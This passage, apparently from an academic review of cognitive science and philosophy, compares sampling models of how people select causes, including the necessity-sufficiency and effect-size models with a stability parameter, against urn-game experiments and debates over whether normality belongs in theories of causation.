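Replays that follow only the odds ignore what actually happened. If green and blue balls are both rare, Joe draws neither in most of the imagined rounds. That is a strange alternative to a round in which he drew both. Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp had dealt with this problem in 2015, in a model of how people answer questions such as whether someone would still have cooked bacon if the smoke alarm had not gone off. Their model has a stability parameter, s, which keeps the imagined worlds close to the actual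 one. For each basic variable, the imagined world copies the actual value with probability s, and otherwise takes a value at the real odds. An event that happened with a prior probability of p therefore appears in a share

s + (1 − s)p

of the imagined worlds. If s is 0.5, a green ball with a 10% chance turns up in 55% of the replays. If s is 0, what happened makes no difference, and if s is 1, every replay repeats the actual round.

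In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) use this account of sampling in a theory of how people select causes. They treat sampling as a convenient way to describe the calculation and do not insist that people actually imagine a series of rounds.

### The necessity and sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues assume that people do one of two things, depending on what they happen to sample. If they imagine a world without the event, they check whether it was necessary, by keeping everything else as it was and seeing whether the outcome disappears. If they imagine a world with the event, they check whether it was sufficient, by letting other things vary and seeing whether the outcome still follows. The strength of a cause C is the average of the two answers, weighted by how often each check occurs:

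strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

P(C) is the share of imagined worlds that contain C. People mostly imagine a rare event as absent, so its score depends mainly on whether it was necessary for the outcome. A common event's score depends mainly on whether it was sufficient.

Morris and colleagues simplified the model for the two boxes by assuming that people sample at the real odds. Let a be the probability of the event in question (the green ball) and b the probability of the other event (the blue ball). When Joe needs both, the green ball was certainly necessary, so necessity is 1. It is sufficient only if he also draws a blue ball, so sufficiency is b. The score is

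(1 − a) × 1 + a × b = 1 − a(1 − b).

If green has a probability of 0.1 and blue 0.9, green scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If the probabilities are swapped, green scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The model therefore produces both abnormal inflation and supersession.

When either ball is enough, the green ball was not necessary, because the blue one would have won the dollar anyway. But the green ball is always sufficient. The score is then (1 − a) × 0 + a × 1 = a, so a rare green ball is a weaker cause than a common one, which is abnormal deflation. The blue ball's probability does not appear in the score, so the model cannot produce reverse supersession.

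### The effect-size model

Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, starts from the idea that causal judgments may serve to pick out causes that are useful to know about. These are causes that would bring about the outcome in many circumstances, not just the ones that happened to hold. Scientists look for something similar when they calculate the effect size of a treatment.

In Quillien's model, a person samples many possible worlds, intervenes to change the candidate cause in each, and sees how much the outcome changes. The candidate's score is the average change, adjusted for how much the cause and the outcome vary across the sampled worlds. The intervention prevents a falling barometer from counting as a cause of a storm, since pushing its needle down does not produce a storm.

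If nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, the score is simply the correlation between them across the sampled worlds. This makes it easy to work out for two independent events that were both necessary. At a stability of zero, Joe draws a green ball with probability a and wins with probability ab. Every win includes a green ball, so the covariance of the two is

ab − a × ab = ab(1 − a).

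The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p), which gives a(1 − a) for the green ball and ab(1 − ab) for the win. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

ab(1 − a) / √[a(1 − a) × ab(1 − ab)] = √[b(1 − a)/(1 − ab)].

The expression inside the last square root is the share of Joe's losses in which only the green ball was missing. He loses with probability 1 − ab, and he loses with a blue ball but no green one with probability b(1 − a). The share is large when green is rare and blue is common, which is when people give the green ball its highest ratings.

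If either ball is enough, the same steps give

√[a(1 − b)/(a + b − ab)].

The expression inside this square root is the share of Joe's wins in which he drew a green ball but no blue one. It grows as green becomes more common, which is abnormal deflation, and shrinks as blue becomes more common, which is reverse supersession.

The table gives the green ball's score in both models, with stability at zero.

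| Chance of green | Chance of blue | Both needed: necessity and sufficiency | Both needed: effect size | Either enough: necessity and sufficiency | Either enough: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

### How well the models fit the two-box ratings

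Morris and colleagues measured each model's fit by correlating its scores with people's average ratings across the 100 versions of each game. Quillien later added the effect-size model to the comparison and also tried an adjusted version of every model, in which the green ball's score depends on how it compares with the blue ball's. If G and B are the original scores for green and blue, the adjusted score for green is e^G/(e^G + e^B).

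| Model | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Effect size | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, adjusted | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Effect size, adjusted | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The effect-size model fits clearly better than its rival when Joe needs both balls. When either ball is enough, it fits worse unless Quillien makes the adjustment, in which case the two models fit equally well. But the two adjusted scores always add up to 1, as if people divided a fixed amount of causality between the balls, an idea that Kominsky and colleagues had rejected.

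Morris and colleagues also tested a version of Halpern and Hitchcock's account in which an event with a probability above one half is never a cause. This version fit people's ratings less well than the necessity and sufficiency model when both balls were needed. When either ball was enough, its scores fell as the green ball became more common, while people's ratings rose.

The formulas explain how well the models fit people's ratings. When both balls are needed and blue is certain, each model's score for green stays the same however rare green is, and people's ratings also stopped depending on green's probability. The models' predictions differ when green is certain. Its necessity and sufficiency score is then b, so supersession should be strongest. The effect-size score approaches zero whatever the value of b, so supersession should disappear, as it did in the data.

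That model also reproduces the sudden drop in green's rating at certainty, without a special rule for enabling conditions. With the blue ball at 50%, green's score falls from 0.41 to 0.30 as its probability rises from 80% to 90%, then to zero at 100%. People's ratings dropped less far, to 0.27.

The effect-size model predicts the sizes of the effects much less accurately when either ball is enough. With the other ball at 50%, it predicts that raising green's probability from 10% to 90% will increase green's score by 0.39 (deflation), and that raising blue's will reduce green's score by 0.68 (reverse supersession). The slopes that Morris and colleagues measured imply changes of only about 0.08 and 0.04 over the same range. The model therefore gets the order wrong, because reverse supersession was the smaller effect. The small size of both changes is not a serious problem, since ratings need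 not use the whole scale. Raising the stability to 0.73 does not correct the order, as the predicted changes are then 0.04 for deflation and 0.31 for reverse supersession.

The effect-size model correctly predicts the direction of all four effects, and the necessity and sufficiency model correctly predicts three. But reverse supersession was so weak in the data that leaving it out reduces a model's fit only slightly, and less than greatly exaggerating it does.

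### When the models disagree

The models are hard to tell apart in simple cases with two events and one outcome, because they make the same predictions about when a rare event should seem more causal. Quillien and Lucas therefore designed games with more events.

In the first, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls, one more than needed, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity and sufficiency model predicts higher ratings for the likely draws, whereas the effect-size model predicts them for the unlikely ones, because in most imagined rounds the player gets both of the likely balls and winning depends on getting one of the unlikely ones. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 out of 9 on average and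 the likely ones 5.35. Abnormal inflation can therefore occur even when the event was not necessary, contrary to the necessity and sufficiency model.

The second game has three urns, in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls are coloured, and the player needs two coloured balls. One group read that the player had drawn three coloured balls. A second group read that the player had drawn coloured balls from the first two urns and a black ball from the third.

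| Urn | Three coloured balls drawn | Two coloured balls drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 5% coloured | 5.52 | 7.65 |
| 50% coloured | 6.52 | 6.36 |
| 95% coloured | 5.12 | Black ball |

When the player drew three coloured balls, people gave the highest rating to the draw that was neither rare nor common. This is hard to explain if people simply prefer surprising causes, or reliable ones. In a typical imagined round, the player gets the common ball and misses the rare one, so the result depends on the remaining draw.

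The second column is the best evidence for stability. The ratings of the first two urns reversed order between the groups, even though the odds were the same for both. Anyone who sampled only by the odds would have rated them in the same order each time. If imagined worlds stay close to the actual one, the player in the second case often draws a black ball from the 95% urn and needs both of the others, and the rare ball is then the harder one to get. The effect-size model's scores correlated at 0.99 with the five average ratings when stability was above zero, but at only 0.25 when it was zero. These correlations rest on only five averages, but the reversal came from over 500 people.

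In the third game, the player needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball. The result about stability was similar, in that what the player had actually drawn changed which draw seemed most important. But this time the necessity and sufficiency model correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.98) than the effect-size model did (0.80).

The last experiment used videos of a pinball game. A flipper at the top sends the ball to one of two lower flippers, and the player wins if the lower flipper sends it into a bucket. The 357 participants rated whether the player had won because the top flipper sent the ball the way it did. Their average rating was 7.11 when the flipper on the other side pointed away from its bucket, but 4.95 when it pointed towards its bucket and the player would have won either way. They also gave slightly higher ratings when the flipper on the other side usually pointed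 away (6.10 against 5.91). The ball never reached that flipper, so its usual position could affect the ratings only through what people thought might have happened. The difference is small, but the effect-size model predicted it and the necessity and sufficiency model did not.

For each model, Quillien and Lucas fitted a single stability value to the last three of these games together. The value was 0.73 for the effect-size model and 0.15 for the necessity and sufficiency model. A wide range of values would fit the older data adequately, including the two-box ratings.

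### Why stability matters for broken norms

Stability also affects what the models predict when two people break rules. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) tested the necessity and sufficiency model's prediction that the effect of one norm violation depends on whether another factor also violates a norm. About 1,000 people judged cases involving moral norms and 3,000 judged cases involving norms of proper functioning, and the interaction was robust.

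If two agents' actions are both necessary for an outcome, the necessity and sufficiency model can be applied with a sampling probability of 0.1 for an action that breaks a norm and 0.9 for one that follows a norm. Breaking a norm then raises an agent's score by 0.72 if the other agent has also broken one (from 0.19 to 0.91), but only by 0.08 if the other agent has not (from 0.91 to 0.99).

The effect-size model with zero stability predicts a slight difference in the opposite direction, with increases of 0.20 and 0.26. But if stability is 0.73, the increases become 0.38 and 0.25, and the model predicts the same kind of interaction as the rival model. Evidence against sampling purely by probability may therefore be compatible with sampling that stays close to what happened.

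With the two boxes, the probabilities of the balls had largely separate effects except near certainty, but the necessity and sufficiency model predicts a strong interaction there too. Either people treat broken norms differently from rare balls, or the model exaggerates how much the two events interact.

### What might produce stability?

The stability parameter describes how close imagined worlds stay to the actual one but does not explain why they stay close. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, suggest that limited effort may be the reason. In one of their models, a person starts from the actual situation and makes random changes to it, one at a time. After many changes, the frequencies of the imagined worlds would match their ordinary probabilities, but people make only a few, so their imagined worlds still resemble what happened.

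They tested this model with 47 students, who learned how four hormones influence one another in mice. These causal links were probabilistic, unlike the strict rules of the urn games. Each student answered 56 questions about how probable a hormone was in general, what would have been true of a particular mouse if one of its hormones had been different, and which hormone was responsible for another.

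The step-by-step model fitted about as well as the one with a stability parameter, and one or the other fitted best for about 70% of the students. A model that ignored the mouse's actual hormones fitted worst. This supports the idea that people start from what happened, but none of the models predicted the full range of answers. The models may work better for games with exact rules than for everyday causes, which usually make their effects likely rather than certain.

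### The accident, sampled

Mr. Jones's accident required four events, so the formula for two necessary events applies if b is now the probability that the other three all happen. Suppose the four events are independent and have these invented probabilities: 0.01 that the truck charges into the intersection, 0.1 that Mr. Jones takes the shore road, 0.7 that he brakes at an amber light, and 0.9 that he leaves at his regular time.

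For the truck, b is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063, and all four events happen together with a probability of 0.00063. The truck's score is

√[0.063 × 0.99 / 0.99937] ≈ 0.25.

The table gives the other scores and the number of students who made each change in their first "If only..." thought about the route version.

| Event | Effect size, stability 0 | Effect size, stability 0.73 | Necessity and sufficiency, stability 0 | "If only" answers |
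|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck charges | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 13 |
| He takes the shore road | 0.075 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 33 |
| He brakes at the light | 0.016 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 14 |
| He leaves at his regular time | 0.008 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 2 |

Both models put the truck first, but the students most often changed the route. The models are about causes, so this difference doesn't count against them. The Dublin students who rated causes also put the other driver first and the route second. Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering could not rank those two without a further assumption, but here the ranking follows from the probabilities. The agreement is still weak evidence, since the students may have rated the driver highly because he was to blame, and the calculation leaves out blame.

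When several independent events were all necessary, the effect-size model always ranks them from rarest to most common, so different numbers would put the route first only if they made the shore road rarer than the charging truck. Stability changes only the gaps in their scores. With stability at 0.73, the model puts the truck barely ahead of the route, although the Dublin students rated the driver 1.6 points higher than the route on a scale from 0 to 8.

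The same rule has trouble with the exact moment Mr. Jones reached the intersection. If the chance of his arriving in that particular second was one in a thousand, the rule makes his timing the strongest cause, ahead of the truck. No student imagined him arriving a few seconds earlier or later, which fits norm theory's distinction between the improbable and the abnormal. A model that samples by probability cannot make that distinction. People might still name bad timing if asked for the cause, but timing was not on the Dublin students' list.

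### Causes made of several events

People often name more than one event as the cause, as when someone blames a stomach ache on the cake and the pie together. Sampling models can account for this without being extended. They treat "green and blue" as a single event that happens when both balls come up, and measure how much the outcome depends on it.

Konuk and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments. The first, with 356 people, repeated the game with the 5%, 50% and 95% urns, in which the player draws three balls and needs two coloured ones. As before, the 50% urn got the highest rating among single draws, and the other two hardly differed. If people rated a pair by averaging the ratings of its two draws, the 5% and 50% pair should therefore have scored about the same as the 50% and 95% pair. But people rated the second pair clearly higher.

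The effect-size model predicts this preference. At zero stability, the 50% and 95% pair has a correlation of 0.95 with winning, because almost every win includes both balls. The 5% and 50% pair has a correlation of only 0.16. Across the three pairs, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.83 for the effect-size model and 0.80 for the necessity and sufficiency model. Averaging people's ratings of the single draws gave a correlation of −0.65, so its predictions tended to be lower for the pairs people rated higher. Three pairs are too few to choose between the two sampling models, but the averaging account clearly fails.

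Even here, the models did not capture people's general preference for pairs over single draws. People may have preferred pairs because a pair gives a fuller account of what happened.

The second experiment shows that longer explanations are not always better. Two urns contained purple balls and two contained yellow, and the player won by drawing two balls of the same colour. In one round, the player drew both purple balls and one yellow one, so the yellow ball had no effect on the result. Of the 311 participants, 260 gave the purple pair the highest possible rating, and 171 gave the yellow ball the lowest. People rated any other cause lower when the yellow ball was added to it, and the drop was larger than the models predicted.

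Quillien had already acknowledged a related weakness in the effect-size model. In the story of Suzy and Billy, the model assigns some causal strength to Billy's throw, because his rock would have made the difference in other possible worlds. Quillien and Lucas therefore assume that people first identify the causes, as Halpern and Pearl's definition is meant to do, and then rank them. This assumption still does not settle how to treat a pair of events when only one of them was a cause.

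The models matched people's ratings less well when the player drew all four coloured balls. People rated pairs of the same colour 7.02 on average and mixed pairs only 4.90. The effect-size model rated one of the mixed pairs above the purple pair, and its scores correlated only 0.45 with people's ratings. For the necessity and sufficiency model, the correlation was −0.18. There are two ways to win under the rule, and people seem to keep the parts of each way together. A correlation with winning doesn't reflect that grouping. A simpler possibility is that people like explanations that mention balls of one colour.

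The models failed most on losing rounds. When the player drew four white balls and lost, the models' scores correlated negatively with people's ratings (−0.38 and −0.42). The player needs only one white ball from each colour's pair of urns to lose, so no single one of the four was necessary. The models therefore give higher scores to the white balls that were most likely to be drawn. People gave higher ratings to the unlikely ones, as they do when every event is necessary.

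Konuk and colleagues suggest that people judge losses against a stricter standard than the rules require, as though losing meant drawing no coloured balls. They compare this to how "The boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did, although it could strictly be true if only one of them hadn't. They think participants understood the game but used this stricter idea of losing when weighing causes. Adding a parameter for how often people use the stricter standard raised the correlations for this round to 0.82 and 0.87.

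They fitted the new parameter to the same answers it was meant to explain, so the improvement shows only that the idea could be right. The idea might also explain why there was no abnormal deflation in Gerstenberg and Icard's case with two blocked balls. If people think of failure in that game as both balls being blocked, each blockage seems necessary, which would work against deflation.

The effect-size model's best-fitting stability value also differed between these experiments, at 0.89 in the first and 0.21 in the second. If stability reflects how people imagine alternatives, it is unclear why it should differ so much between two similar urn games. The fitted value may partly compensate for things the model leaves out, such as how people group the balls by colour.

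## Should normality be part of what causation is?

The sampling models describe how people judge causes, and the experiments support the claim that normality affects those judgments. A philosopher could accept all the models' predictions and still deny that causation itself has anything to do with what is normal. Similarly, tasters who know that a wine was expensive may rate it more highly, but the price is not part of its flavour. Whether a theory of causation should include normality depends on what people are doing when they name the match and not the oxygen as the cause of a fire. They could be applying the idea of a cause correctly, choosing what is worth mentioning, or making a mistake.

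### Causes and "the" cause

David Lewis held that our interests, not causation, determine which cause we call "the" cause. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock that fits this view, a traffic engineer might blame a serious car accident on the design of the road, an educator on the driver's poor training, a sociologist on the pub near the highway, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. On Lewis's view, all four can be right, because each picks one item from the same list of causes. Ned Hall calls this the egalitarian sense of "cause", in which a full inventory of a forest fire's causes must include the oxygen and the dry wood.

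Halpern and Hitchcock also want an egalitarian notion, but they think the structural equations already provide it. They regard actual causation as a more specialised notion that people use after the event to assign responsibility for an outcome. In their view, ordinary language hides the difference because people use the verb "cause" for both. They expect critics to object that normality would make causation subjective, value-laden and vague. They reply that the equations stay objective, and that critics should not expect actual causation to be objective. The objection is weaker against statistical norms, since how often something happens is a fact about the world.

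McDonald explains in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* that making normality part of causation threatens realism about causation. If a department's rule about who may take pens helps determine what caused a shortage, then what caused it depends partly on people's minds and conventions.

Both sides agree that dependence is objective and that interests affect which cause people name. As Halpern and Hitchcock see it, they disagree only about whether actual causation belongs with the objective dependence or with the part that interests affect. The disagreement matters when people refuse to call something a cause at all. If someone says that the match was the cause of the fire, Lewis can add that the oxygen was another cause. But selection among causes can't explain why someone denies that an unneeded antidote caused the victim's survival. The antidote should not count as a cause at all,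 so a theory needs some way to exclude it.

### Omissions that nobody expected to matter

Omissions provide one of the strongest arguments for including norms. On Sarah McGrath's account, an omission causes an outcome only if the omitted act would have been a normal way of preventing it. The gardener was supposed to water the flowers, so watering by the gardener would have been a normal way to prevent their death, but watering by the Queen would not. A theory based on dependence alone has to count both omissions as causes or neither.

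*Cause by Omission and Norm*, an article about unwatered plants, defends this solution with new experiments that strengthen the case that people rely on norms when they judge omissions. Lewis could still reply that the Queen's omission was a cause that nobody has any reason to mention.

Refusing to count any omission as a cause has its own difficulties. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding their breath. It is unclear whether holding one's breath is an action or only an absence of breathing.

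McGrath's account may also exclude too much. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that mechanisms of double prevention are counterexamples to accounts of this kind. In double prevention, one event removes something that was blocking another. In many guns, for instance, pulling the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring. The catch's absence from the spring's path is normal, because the gun was designed to work that way, but it is still part of how pulling the trigger fires the gun.

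A similar problem affects ordinary events. Suppose a dam holds during abnormally heavy rain and a town escapes a flood. Dams normally hold, so a world in which this one broke seems less normal than the actual world, and the dam's holding would not count as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that what is typical for the dam could depend on the rain, so that breaking under such a load would not be atypical. The dam's holding then counts as a cause, as it should, but the modeller must also decide what the dam's typical behaviour depends on.

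### Taking the Queen out of the model

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue against adding normality to causal models. According to Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, they have three objections to defaults (the values that variables normally take): defaults are unnecessary, unclear, and give an implausible account of the psychology.

They use the gardener and the Queen to argue that defaults are unnecessary. Let G = 1 if the gardener waters the flowers, Q = 1 if the Queen does, and F = 1 if the flowers live. The equation is

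F = max(G, Q),

and in fact all three variables are 0. Changing either G or Q to 1 saves the flowers, so both omissions pass the but-for test. Blanchard and Schaffer respond that the model is a bad one. A good model, they say, includes only possibilities that we are willing to take seriously, and the Queen arriving with a watering can is not among them. Without Q, the equation becomes

F = G,

and the gardener's omission is the only one left that can be a cause. They add that modellers need this rule for other purposes anyway, so it is not a device for getting rid of the Queen.

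Fischer replies that the rule reintroduces normality implicitly, because what people take seriously presumably depends on what they consider normal. Someone who believed that the Queen was in charge of the flowers and that the gardener was not supposed to touch them would keep Q and leave out G. This odd belief would then distort the causal model itself, whereas with defaults it would affect only the ordering. Fischer prefers to confine unclear judgments about normality to the ordering, where they do less damage.

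The rule also cannot explain most of the effects of frequency. If 90% of the balls in a box are green, drawing another colour is still a serious possibility, so the model has to include the draw. Yet people rate the green ball differently when its probability is 90% than when it is 10%. Leaving out variables can remove a candidate cause completely, but it cannot make one cause slightly stronger than another.

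The repair works better for the unneeded antidote, where the model needs an extra variable rather than one fewer. Blanchard and Schaffer say a model must contain enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation. McDonald objects that they leave unclear which structure is essential, and proposes a more definite rule, Evident Mediation, which requires a model to include every partially mediating variable. Roughly, this is a variable that carries part of one variable's influence on another.

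Counting the paths from causes to effects shows the difference this makes. In the dry forest, one path runs to the fire from the lightning and another from the match. Adding a variable for a small brush fire along either path still leaves two paths. In the coffee example, one path runs to the victim's survival from the poison and another from the antidote. Adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison creates a third, because poison now affects survival both directly and through its neutralisation. The two examples therefore have different causal structures after all, and no norm is needed to tell them apart.

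This is a good reason not to base the case for defaults on the unneeded antidote. The story of the two scheming bodyguards is harder for critics of defaults, because the second bodyguard actually adds poison, which the antidote neutralises. Adding the same variable to that model leaves the antidote as a cause of survival. Critics must either find another missing variable or accept that the antidote was a cause. Accepting this would not be absurd, since Halpern and Hitchcock say that most people, but by no means all, think the antidote was not a cause.

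### Who chooses the ordering?

Blanchard and Schaffer object that defaults are unclear and "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise theory. A theorist who dislikes a result can change the normality ordering until it goes away. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that a modeller has to defend the ordering, as a lawyer would.

Halpern and Hitchcock give a legal example in which a pedestrian who is legally crossing a street jumps out of the way of a car and injures a bystander. The pedestrian is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too. Lawyers can argue about what a reasonable person would do, but neither side can simply declare the jump abnormal.

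Modellers already have a similar freedom when they choose variables. Halpern and Hitchcock asked whether adding variables could keep changing a causal verdict. The verdict can switch between yes and no indefinitely, even when each new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones. Under suitable assumptions about normality, however, adding variables can change the verdict from yes to no but not back again. A normality ordering therefore limits the arbitrariness that comes from choosing variables, although the choice of ordering introduces some of its own.

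Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, finds this kind of defence inadequate, arguing that normality orderings are unclear, face counterexamples, and predict conflicting intuitions where people's causal judgments are firm. Nappo concludes that structural equations are useful for representing causal structure but cannot provide a complete theory of what caused what, even with an added normality ordering.

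### How much do frequencies settle?

Frequencies seem to be the best evidence for a normality ordering because anyone can count them before deciding what caused the outcome. Some prescriptive norms lack this advantage. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that nobody can tell whether a person has broken the rule "don't cause problems" without first deciding whether that person caused a problem.

But how frequent an event is depends on what someone chooses to count. Some readers objected to Halpern and Hitchcock that poisoning a drink is not atypical for an assassin, since assassins do that for a living. Halpern and Hitchcock replied that it is morally wrong and unusual from the victim's perspective. Poisoning may be common among assassins' jobs, but it is extremely rare among the victim's cups of coffee. Both frequencies are objective, yet they support opposite orderings of normality.

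The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised a harder case, in which a neighbour known to be unreliable is asked to water some flowers. This neighbour keeps such promises one time in ten, while neighbours in general keep them nine times in ten. Watering is less normal than not watering by this neighbour's own record, so the omission is not a cause, but it is a cause if normality depends on how neighbours in general behave. If the personal record were the right standard, people could escape causal responsibility by becoming known for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that people would see such a neighbour as somewhat less of a cause, and would assign some of the responsibility to the homeowner who chose that neighbour.

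Experiments could show which record people use, but the results so far do not provide a general rule. In the story of the missing pens, Sytsma and colleagues found no effect of the group's habits, and a person's own habits changed the ratings in the opposite direction from the one a frequency-based ordering predicts. Even a consistent result would show only which comparison people make, and we would need a further argument to show that they ought to make it. The effects of frequency are clearest in the two-box game, where the contents of each box settle what to count, but that is the hardest question to answer about an everyday accident.

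Fischer thinks defaults are still worth having, because they help people see what they disagree about. In a 2017 report, Frontex, the European Union's border agency, linked rescue missions near the Libyan coast to a rise in migrant deaths. It argued that the prospect of rescue encouraged more and riskier crossings. Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, disputed this and pointed to other causes, such as a shortage of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias.

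If one side left the rescue missions out of its model, this could mean either that the missions made no difference to the number of crossings, which is a factual claim, or that withdrawing them would be unthinkable, which is a moral one. Fischer's solution is to require both sides to include the missions and to state separately which situation they regard as the default.

That is a strong reason to keep a record of norms alongside the equations, but it does not show that norms are part of causation. Lewis could use both records and say that only the equations are about causes.

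### A bias or a useful habit?

Blanchard and Schaffer's psychological objection is that the experiments reveal a bias. They think people have a norm-free idea of causation, and that a tendency to give norm violations more weight interferes with how they apply it. Blame-based explanations of cases of wrongdoing are similar, but this objection also has to cover cases involving coins and balls.

A simple bias towards unusual events would not explain abnormal deflation. The bias would have to affect which alternatives people imagine, much as in the sampling models. Whether this is an error is a separate question, and the answer depends on the purpose of causal judgment. Frequency is relevant if the purpose is to find something worth changing, but a distraction if it is to list everything the outcome depended on.

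Hitchcock and Knobe favour the second purpose, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose a rare event happens 10% of the time and a common one 90% of the time, independently. The table shows how often the outcome occurs if someone makes one of the two events always happen or never happen.

| Change | Both events needed | Either event enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 91% |
| Rare event always happens | 90% | 100% |
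| Common event always happens | 10% | 100% |
| Rare event never happens | 0% | 90% |
| Common event never happens | 0% | 10% |

When both events are needed, someone who wants the outcome gains far more by supplying the rare event. Someone who wants to avoid the outcome can remove either event, but removing the rare one requires intervening on 10% of occasions instead of 90%. When either event is enough, removing the common one does far more to prevent the outcome. The better target is therefore the rare event in the first case and the common event in the second, which matches abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation.

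The calculation holds only if nothing equally harmful replaces what is removed. That condition fails for Mr. Jones if the two roads are equally safe. People who favour abnormal causes may often find a good target for intervention, but a cause is not necessarily a good target just because it is rare.

### Lessons that hold elsewhere

According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that causal judgments have a different use, which is to identify portable relations, meaning ones that also hold in other settings. Someone who learns that a lit match started a fire can apply the lesson almost anywhere, because oxygen is almost everywhere. Learning that oxygen started the fire is useful only where something is already burning or about to ignite.

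Lewis gave an example of a causal relation that is hardly portable. He writes a strong letter of recommendation and the candidate gets the job. The runner-up takes a post elsewhere, displacing a third candidate, who moves to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child who later dies. Lewis counts the letter as a cause of the death, but a highly "sensitive" one, because the connection depended on many particular circumstances. Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering can give such a cause a low grade if those circumstances were also unusual.

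Portability explains only some of the effects of frequency. When Joe needs both a green ball and a blue one, drawing green makes a difference only in rounds where he also draws blue. The lesson about green therefore applies in 90% of rounds if blue has a 90% chance, and in 10% if blue has a 10% chance. This matches supersession. But green's own probability does not affect how often the lesson applies, so portability does not explain abnormal inflation.

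### What a listener can work out

People also give explanations to one another, and a listener may learn more from an explanation than the speaker says. In *Inference from explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) tested this in two experiments. In the first, participants knew how the outcome depended on the possible causes, heard an explanation that named one of them, and inferred how normal that cause was. In the second, they knew how normal the named cause was and inferred the causal structure. Both results held for statistical and prescriptive norms.

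Gerstenberg and Icard's animations show how much a listener could learn. When both balls got through, 96% of participants named the ball that usually failed if both were needed, and 22% if one was enough. Suppose a listener knows which ball usually fails, considers the two rules equally likely, and hears a speaker name that ball. If speakers choose as those participants did, the probability that both balls were needed is

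0.96 / (0.96 + 0.22) ≈ 0.81.

If the speaker names the ball that usually gets through, the probability that one ball was enough is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.04), or about 0.95. The listener can therefore learn a good deal about the rule from one short sentence. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues have since begun to study how people learn causal structures by combining explanations with their own observations.

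This benefit does not explain why people favour abnormal causes in the first place, because listeners can draw inferences from the custom only once it exists. If speakers did the reverse, naming the common event when both events were needed and the rare one when either was enough, a listener who knew the custom could learn just as much.

Recent work tries to derive the custom from speakers' goals. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, start from the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They combine this with a formal theory of conversation and find that subtle effects of norms on causal judgment follow without further assumptions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) likewise argues that several features built into earlier definitions of explanation emerge from the exchange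 between speaker and listener.

If these accounts succeed, they help Lewis's side of the dispute. Speakers could have a fully egalitarian idea of causation and still name the abnormal event when both events were needed for the outcome, because that answer would be the most useful. The accounts would also improve on Lipton's suggestion that people mention what is news to the listener, which could not explain abnormal deflation.

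The accounts still have to fit what people do when they are unsure of the facts. In most experiments, participants know everything that happened and only have to choose among the causes. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 284 people also had to infer some of the events. They used the available evidence to infer them and showed the usual patterns of causal selection, but their preferred explanations differed in important ways from the predictions.
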